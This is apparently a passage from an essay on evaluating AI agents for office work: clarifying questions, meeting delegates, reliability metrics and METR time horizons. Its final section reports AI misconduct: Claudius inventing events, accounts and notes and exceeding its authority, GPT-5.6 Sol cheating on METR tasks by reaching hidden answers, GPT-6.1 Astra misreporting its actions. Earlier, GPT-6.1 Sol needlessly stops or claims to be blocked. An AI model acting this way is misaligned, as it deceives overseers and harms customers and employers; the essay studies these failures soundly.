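Newman asked how to usefully measure an AI's ability to ask clarifying questions, and there is still little evidence on it. GDPval's shortened prompts didn't test this ability, because GPT-5 couldn't ask any questions. The best large-scale results come from *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), although asking questions wasn't its main subject.

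In one experiment, researchers simulated six months in a company, with 120 outstanding tasks spread over 44 employees. Without being given a task, the agent had to read one employee's email, chats, calendar and files, list what that person still had to do, and then do it. The researchers tested 17 models in the same software. Overall scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, where 1 would mean finding every task and doing it perfectly.

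Weak models often missed tasks or took on requests meant for someone else. The strongest models found nearly all their tasks and lost most of their marks while doing the work. Some good models were also bad at recognising when a request had already been completed. Of the completed requests that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open. This barely affected its overall score, but an employee who kept responding to completed requests would soon annoy her colleagues.

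GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh overall. It stopped to ask something or reported that it was blocked in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Three tasks required a summary of a risk ledger. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask every time, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine of its attempts, so the workspace evidently contained enough material.

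Other questions seem more reasonable. Models often stopped to ask because two requests on the same day concerned the same account and seemed to set conflicting rules. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, each with its own correct result. A careful employee might also have asked, and would probably have had an answer within minutes. In the simulation nobody replies, so an agent that stops to ask gets little or no credit.

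The experiment therefore shows which models too often ask for answers they could find themselves, but not whether they ask when only a colleague knows the answer, as in some of the tasks that Xu and colleagues wrote. An agent that asked about everything might do well on those tasks and terribly on this test. A better test would mix the two kinds of task and count both needless questions and necessary ones that the agent didn't ask.

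| Benchmark | What the agent has to find | High score |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Facts in the firm's systems or known to colleagues | 30.3% of tasks finished (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| APEX-Agents | The relevant files in a project | 43.5% of tasks passed at the first attempt (Claude Opus 5) |
| WorkWorlds | The relevant files among all those an employee can see | 79.5% of criteria met (Claude Opus 5) |
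| AutoBuddy | The tasks themselves | 0.70 out of 1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The scores aren't comparable because some count only finished tasks and others include partial credit. None is for GPT-6 Astra.

### Speaking for someone who isn't there

Meetings are harder to test because a useful remark has to be relevant and come at the right moment. Some systems only answer questions during a meeting. *MeetBench-XL* (2026) evaluates their answers on accuracy, completeness, brevity, clarity and whether they meet the user's need. A delegate, which attends in place of an absent person, also has to decide when to speak unprompted.

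In *Meeting Delegate* (2025), Hu and colleagues tested models as meeting delegates. According to *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026), they found that models working from a prompt alone stayed silent when they should have spoken, repeated points, strayed off topic or spoke at the wrong time. Khan and colleagues rebuilt the approach with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with their own system.

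They used recordings of 137 meetings in which four people, playing roles such as marketing expert and industrial designer, plan a remote control. The delegate takes one person's place. It gets a profile of that person and a briefing, both drawn from the first 60% of the meeting, and then follows the rest turn by turn. A good contribution makes the same point the real person went on to make, comes within a few turns of the opportunity, and doesn't invent anything or repeat what people had already settled.

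In one meeting, the group asked whether there were lights beneath the remote's buttons. The delegate's briefing included a point about where to put the lights. The simple delegate stayed silent, but the new system suggested putting them around or inside the buttons, and the real designer's next remark was almost the same.

| What the delegate did at each opportunity | GPT-4o with the transcript | GPT-4o in the new system |
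|---|---|---|
| Made the absent person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |

The new system keeps a running record of the topic, the open questions, what people have already covered, each person's position and who is likely to speak next. It chooses a point before putting it into words. Giving GPT-4o more of the raw transcript didn't produce the same improvement, so the record seems to help the system find an opening. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are better evidence of what such software adds than of how today's best models would do.

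The 52.2% figure may be too harsh, because some of the remarks that earned no credit made a different point from the briefing, which the group might have welcomed. But the test is also lenient, because it only covers moments when the absent person spoke. A delegate that talked through the whole meeting would therefore do better on the test than in a real meeting. Khan and colleagues do report that off-topic remarks became more common by about five percentage points.

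The recordings also can't react to the delegate. If it says something silly, the meeting carries on as it originally did, and nobody asks the delegate to agree to a deadline. In a real meeting, the delegate might commit an absent designer to two weeks' work that she can't do, so her colleagues would need to know which decisions it could make for her.

### "Prepare the usual update for Thursday's meeting"

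Suppose a coordinator in her second week gets this one-line request from her manager. The meeting is about a warehouse the company plans to open in spring.

| What she must find out | Where the fact is | Can she guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Which meeting, and when people need the update | The calendar | There's no need, unless Thursday has two meetings |
| What "usual" means | The last few updates in the shared folder | Yes, she can safely copy their length and layout |
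| How much the company has spent | The accounts system | No, but she can look it up |
| What the team promised last time | The minutes, if someone took good ones | No |
| Whether the opening date still stands | Her manager's memory of a phone call on Tuesday | No, and nothing in the files suggests that it has changed |
| Who will read it | The invitation, which now includes the landlord | No, she should ask before including the budget |
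| Whether to send it herself | Earlier emails | Yes, if she leaves a draft, since her manager can still send it |

She should guess when guessing would waste less time on average than asking. If there's a 10% chance that the layout is wrong and it would take ten minutes to fix, guessing wastes one minute on average. A question might take three minutes of her manager's time, so she should guess. But if there's a 10% chance that the opening date has moved and correcting everyone's plans would take four hours, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, so she should ask about the date.

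The arithmetic is easy, but she first has to think to ask about the opening date, which she has no particular reason to doubt. A colleague who has watched it move twice would check it automatically. A sensible newcomer can partly make up for not knowing that history by asking a general question, such as whether anything has changed that isn't in the folder. That question would be useful in almost any job, and an AI system could ask it too.

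Users may not want an agent that asks about missing information before it starts work. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang describes how a senior engineer starts on a large project by reading code and documents, talking to people, watching colleagues handle problems and doing a few small tasks before attempting anything big. But people would find it odd if a coding agent began by asking about partner teams and the company's priorities. An agent that doesn't ask may be unable to tell what is missing, or it may be behaving as its developers thought users would prefer.

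### Gwern's amnesiac assistant

The essayist Gwern argues that we shouldn't take this kind of failure as a sign of low intelligence. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, he suggests asking whether you could give the same task to a capable human who worked for free, had amnesia and could communicate only by email. If you couldn't, the problem can't be that the AI is artificial. Capable human assistants often fail for lack of context, and some companies that supply them make new clients fill in forms and take a short course on how to use an assistant.

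His example is a short essay he wrote about why cats suddenly bite people who are stroking them. Several language models contributed less than 5% of its value. Yet he thought even models from 2024 could probably have written it if they'd had his notes, his earlier writing and a way to edit his website.

Gwern is right that a system without the relevant files may be very intelligent and still be no use. In our coordinator's case, knowing about Tuesday's phone call isn't a mental ability, since anyone the manager had told would know.

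But his imaginary assistant lacks both access to files and the ability to remember new information. An employer can fix the lack of access by opening the files, but that wouldn't fix the amnesia. People don't normally have amnesia, and a human assistant who began with nothing but emails would know a good deal about Gwern's work after six months. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to keep new information as one of ten parts of general intelligence, so by their definition the amnesia is evidence against AGI, even if the lack of access is not.

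Lack of access doesn't explain every failure. Hua and Lian's agents could open all the evidence they needed, but in about 27% of cases they didn't read it. They seem to have searched poorly, though a new employee with hundreds of files and nobody to ask would miss things too.

I think general intelligence includes the ability to gather context. Someone in an unfamiliar situation has to notice what she doesn't know and find a way to learn it. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple form of this by giving players no instructions. But nobody should need to know a particular firm's habits on the first day to count as intelligent, any more than they should need to know its telephone numbers. Asking people is also only one way to gather context. A shy mathematician who never asks a colleague anything can still be brilliant if she finds out what she needs some other way.

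Definitions based on work are stricter. Miessler's definition requires a system to do what an average employee does, including getting the missing fact from a colleague. If the firm refuses the system access to the chat, we can't tell whether it meets the definition, because it hasn't had a fair chance to do the job.

### A newcomer with the same access

A fair test would compare the system with a person who is qualified for the job but new to the firm. Both would get the same request, files, deadline and right to ask questions. Colleagues would have to answer the system as fully as they answer the person. Otherwise, the system could fail because people ignored its messages.

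Giving the agent and the newcomer equal time complicates the comparison, because the agent could skim 775 files before the newcomer finished reading three. An employer would welcome that advantage, but someone comparing how efficiently they learn should also record how much each one read and how many minutes of colleagues' time each one used.

None of the workplace simulations above reports how new employees would do on the same tasks. Hua and Lian had experts confirm that the files contained enough evidence for each criterion, but they don't report having new employees look for it. People also send documents to the wrong list and forget to follow up, and without a comparison we can't tell whether finishing 30% of the tasks, or earning 70% of the credit, is worse than a person would do in her first week.

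The missing comparison wouldn't be very expensive. Hua and Lian paid their experts $120 an hour. At that rate, if five newcomers each spent a day on each of the study's eight tasks, their wages would total $38,400.

The test should then continue for at least ten weeks, with a similar update due every Thursday. The first week would mostly test whether the system can find things out. By the tenth, the newcomer would know how her manager likes the update and which dates tend to slip, and would probably need to ask only one or two questions. A system that still asked the same seven questions, or still missed the same fact, would have failed to learn the job. Gwern's objection wouldn't apply, because the system would have had the same access as she did all along.

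## How often it must succeed: measuring reliability

A system that prepares one good update for a weekly meeting may still fail to prepare ten in a row. If it has a 90% chance of success each week, and one week doesn't affect the next, it has only about a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, and a manager can learn little from that about how often the system will repeat a particular success.

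### At least once, or every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter measure for agents, pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. They had customer service in mind, where every caller expects the right refund.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests for an imaginary shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. A program then checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent told her what she needed to know. When the researchers repeat a task, the request stays the same but the customer's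 wording varies.

To estimate pass^k, the researchers calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The researchers then average the results over all tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded at about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. Current models are far stronger, but a model that sometimes fails a task is still less likely to succeed eight times in a row than once.

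| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 | 30 successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 43% | 4% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 92% | 74% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A coordinator who does 30 small tasks a day and gets 99% of them right will have about three error-free days in four. She will almost never have an error-free month, and few managers would expect one. The table assumes that failures are independent. If they come in clusters, perhaps because a bad instruction spoils a morning's work, she will have more error-free days but also some days with many errors.

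### What an average of 50% can hide

Two systems with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. One might always succeed at half of its tasks and always fail at the other half, while the other has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task.

| | Average | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds at half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance at every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

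A manager could learn which tasks the first system does and hand those over permanently, but she would have to check everything the second system does. If checking is easy, as it is for code with good automatic tests, the second system is more useful. She can run it eight times on a task and keep an answer that works, while rerunning the first system would never help with the half of the tasks it can't do.

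GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance of success at every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. The actual figure falls between these, which means that GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar mixture for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of these tasks, failed every time at another third, and varied on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the tasks where it varied, its pass^8 would be about 33% and its pass@8 about 67%. GPT-5 may still sometimes fail the tasks it passed every time, because METR normally runs each task only six times, and a model with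 a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs a little more than half the time.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. To estimate it, METR times professionals on more than a hundred tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

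A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was "at least 16 hours", and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

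METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. But the kind of curve METR uses would imply one, because shortening a task by a fixed factor always multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons are 16 hours and 4 hours, making a task a quarter as long multiplies the odds by four.

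| Human working time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| About 10 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

So a model with a 50% horizon of two working days might reach 99% only on ten-minute tasks, and even that could be optimistic. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks, so a model may succeed only slightly more often on ten-minute tasks than on half-hour ones. This also means that raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

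Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% threshold "does not address reliable performance". He is right that 50% is a low bar for most jobs, and that nobody has shown the trend at 95% or 99%. But as horizons lengthen, success rates on tasks of a given length also rise. Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing a 27-minute task, and the curve above would give Mythos Preview about a 97% chance. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and expects higher success rates to follow the same pattern.

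The estimates are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Estimates from different dates also aren't exactly comparable. In January, METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

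### Software tasks and office work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. The list includes the model never having to deal with other agents, rarely having to conserve a limited resource, and seldom facing serious consequences for a mistake. In real work, a coordinator who emails the wrong budget to the landlord can't run the task again.

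METR also times people who are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newly hired employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might finish it much faster. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design a new test for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Even so, the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had risen from "clearly below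 the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to an office worker's judgement calls, and the results suggest that success at programming only partly carries over to them.

OpenAI has published figures for real tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give the rates for particular kinds of work.

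| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

The average understates how reliable the agents are at monitoring and overstates how reliable they are with code for running models. OpenAI also warns that the figures depend on what staff choose to delegate. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the rise since March understates the real improvement. The figures are success rates across different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether an agent that failed would have succeeded on a second attempt.

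Naam uses data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap may come from the units, since Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is plausible given what METR's tasks leave out. Naam's figures are probably the better guide for an employer, though they come from two AI companies and don't cover accounts departments.

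### Has reliability kept up with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from how often a system succeeds. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average isn't enough for certification, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

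| Dimension | What it means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | It copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Reworded requests, failing tools, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Its confidence matches its results | Asking how confident it was after each task |
| Safety | It breaks few rules, and its failures do limited harm | A language model looked for violations and rated them |

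They tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files, and did 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. (The other 24 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so some earlier "failures" on them were probably the examiners' fault.)

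Although the models became much more accurate, their overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at a task they had solved on another run, and many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They coped better when tools stopped working. Newer models judged their average chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and such errors matter a good deal in office work.

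Despite this result, the newer models may still be substantially more dependable at getting work done. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't simply rise with accuracy, so they gave agents credit for failing consistently. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)².

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
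| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A model that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time falls from a perfect consistency score to the worst possible one. It is less predictable, but no employer would prefer the model that always fails. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers also suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem.

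The finding is good evidence that capable agents remain hard to predict from one run to the next. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could do payroll every month should also look at pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, because an agent that always fails scores zero on it.

### Ngo's definition by task length

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that AGI be defined relative to time rather than as a single threshold. A *t*-AGI does better at most kinds of mental work than most experts who are given time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI would have to beat them at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and become skilled with new software. A one-month AGI would have to supervise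 large projects and become proficient in a new field, and a one-year AGI would have to beat experts at basically everything.

At the longer times, this makes the ability to learn a job part of the definition. It also allows for human failure, because Ngo compares the system with experts who have limited time and may do the task badly, whereas METR bases most of its task lengths on the people who succeeded. Under Ngo's comparison, a model that succeeds at a very hard task 60% of the time could beat most experts at it.

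Ngo doesn't say how often the system must beat experts, or how bad its losses can be. Suppose a system writes ten legal opinions. Seven are slightly better than an expert's, and three cite cases that don't exist. The system has beaten the expert on most of them, but no law firm would let it work alone. GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate against experts on GDPval's roughly seven-hour tasks raises the same problem. GDPval falls far short of covering most cognitive tasks, so this result doesn't make the model a seven-hour AGI. But if it won at the same rate across the full range of cognitive tasks, Ngo's wording would seem to allow calling it one, however bad the other 40% of its work was.

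Task length also doesn't measure how often a job repeats the same task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which seems right, and much office work is like this. A payroll clerk's year contains few tasks longer than a day, so a one-day AGI could probably do most of them. But if it got 2% of payslips wrong, a firm with 500 employees would send out ten wrong payslips every month. We would need to know both the length of the tasks and the success rate to tell whether the system could do her job.

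### An employee's error rate

If AGI requires reliable knowledge work, "reliable" can only mean about as reliable as the people who do the work now, since no employee would pass a test that required perfection. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but nobody holds bookkeepers to that standard.

Comparing error rates alone would be unfair to people, because colleagues can often predict where a person will make mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper gets three entries in 100 wrong, always among the ten for foreign invoices, which her manager knows she finds confusing. An AI system gets only two in 100 wrong, but they could be anywhere. If checking an entry takes two minutes, her manager can check the ten risky entries in 20 minutes, but would need 200 minutes to check all 100 of the system's.

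| | Bookkeeper | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries per 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Entries the manager must check to find them all | 10 | 100 |
| Time spent checking | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The system is more accurate, but its work takes ten times as long to check. If the manager spent only 20 minutes on its work too, she would find on average 0.2 of its two errors, so the firm would end up with more wrong entries than it has now.

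A fair standard therefore combines the worker's error rate with the effort needed to find the errors and the damage done by those that nobody finds. Rabanser and colleagues likewise write that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. A programmer who reads every suggestion before accepting it can tolerate many bad ones, but when an agent issues refunds on its own, nobody catches a wrong one before it reaches the customer.

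This standard doesn't always favour people. A tired clerk can swap two digits in an entry that nobody would think to check, and some employees hide their mistakes. A system could also become easy to check by marking the entries it is unsure about. If both wrong entries were among ten that it marked, its manager would need only 20 minutes as well. To do this, the system must tell its correct entries from its wrong ones, which is harder than knowing its average accuracy. If an agent reported 98% confidence in every entry, its confidence could be right on average but wouldn't help the manager find the errors. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, newer models hadn't become noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures, and some had got worse.

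### Inability or inconsistency

Repeated runs can help show whether a system lacks an ability or uses it inconsistently. If it fails the same task on every run despite having the right files and working tools, it probably can't do the task. If it succeeds on three runs out of eight, it can do the task in at least one sense.

Eight failures in eight attempts don't prove that a system can't do a task, since a system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time. A few successes may not mean much either, because a system that approves or refuses refunds at random will be right about half the time. Occasional success is good evidence of ability only when luck is unlikely to explain it, as with a long proof or a working program.

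The reason a system's results vary also matters. Some systems fail whenever a customer phrases a request unusually, which suggests that they don't fully understand it. Others fail because a website was down during that run. An examiner can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time, much as Rabanser and colleagues did with reworded requests and broken tools.

Whether inconsistency counts against AGI depends on the work. A mathematician who proves one great theorem and fails at fifty others is brilliant, because other people can check the proof and nobody needs her to prove it again. A pianist who gets through a sonata without mistakes once in eight attempts can't play it yet. Most office work is more like playing the sonata. The accounts have to be right every month, and part of knowing how to do the job is catching your own mistakes before anyone else sees them.

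Under Miessler's definition, AGI must be able to replace an employee, so a low pass^k is strong evidence that a system isn't AGI if the employee would do better on the same tasks. Under the definitions based on mental ability, it is weaker evidence when pass@k is high and luck can't explain the successes. Such a system can do the reasoning the tasks require, but it may not notice when it has gone wrong. A firm can catch those errors from outside only where the work is cheap to check.

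## Truthful reporting and staying within instructions: Project Vend and GPT-6.1 Astra

A manager who can't check all of a worker's output has to rely on what the worker tells her. Suppose she asks a coordinator to reconcile two versions of a budget. He could say he has finished when he hasn't. Or he could reconcile them correctly and then, without asking anyone, cancel a supplier's contract because it looked expensive. Most managers would say he had done the job badly in either case, however clever he was. AI companies and testers have now found both problems in their own systems.

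### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge, so Claudius's share of the work was nearly all knowledge work. (They also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.)

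The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, staff started ordering them, and Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them at a loss. It also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced the end of discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

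Claudius also reported things that hadn't happened. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

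These probably weren't lies in the ordinary sense, since a liar knows the truth and Anthropic found no sign of a plan to mislead anyone. But a customer who sent money to the wrong account would be harmed either way. The false note may be worse than the false remarks, because an agent that relies on notes for its memory could later treat the meeting as a fact. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, but says parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since it had told Claudius that its messages were emails when they were sent through Slack.

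### A better shopkeeper with no authority to hire

The second phase went much better. By December, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business had shops in three cities and had mostly eliminated loss-making weeks. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a request. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

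Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it didn't add much independent judgement.

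Claudius still went beyond its authority. After someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no permission to employ anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that one of them had become the actual chief executive. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

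Most new shopkeepers would know that they couldn't appoint a security officer, though few would know about the onion law or have customers who spend months trying to trick them. Anthropic had also withheld the means to pay suppliers, so that Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. The better commercial results therefore came from a shop where people approved the purchases and reversed the worst decisions. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

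### One model with three time horizons

Anthropic could check its shop's bank balance to see how the business was doing, even if the shopkeeper's reports were false. People who test a model's ability don't always have such a check. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

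METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained material that was supposed to be hidden, including details of the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
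| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. From OpenAI's other test results and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

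Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, failing two and cheating on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if we count cheating as failure, 67% (four of six) if we exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if we count cheating as success. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

The model could perhaps have solved four to eight of the tasks honestly. The runs can't narrow this range, because those in which it cheated don't show whether it would have solved the task otherwise. Discarding those runs would overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

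### When a shortcut counts as doing the work

Even someone who doesn't care about honesty has good reason to count much of this cheating as failure. A model that passes a programming test by finding the expected output hasn't shown that it can write the program. A firm that wants a new program has no hidden answer for the model to find, so the same method would leave the firm with nothing to use.

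The other kind of cheating is harder to judge. Suppose a manager tells a coordinator not to use last year's forecast, but he copies a figure from it that turns out to be right. If she wanted an independent estimate, he hasn't produced one, but if she only thought the old forecast was unreliable, he has arguably done the task and broken a rule. A tester has to decide whether following the rule was part of the task before judging whether he succeeded.

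Cheating can take a lot of skill, so it can show ability even when it isn't the ability the tester wanted to measure. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks may affect how often models cheat. The best remedy is to close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run the task again. If the model then succeeds, it had the ability all along, but an employer would still want to know why it cheated the first time.

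### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had largely solved this problem. The company built a test of whether a model would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on when its task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra twenty-five days after launching its predecessor, Astra. It had planned to release the new model in October for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. In some tests it went beyond the scope of its task without checking, and in some it gave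 an inaccurate account of its actions. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The reports don't identify the evaluations or give scores, so we don't know how often the model misbehaved.

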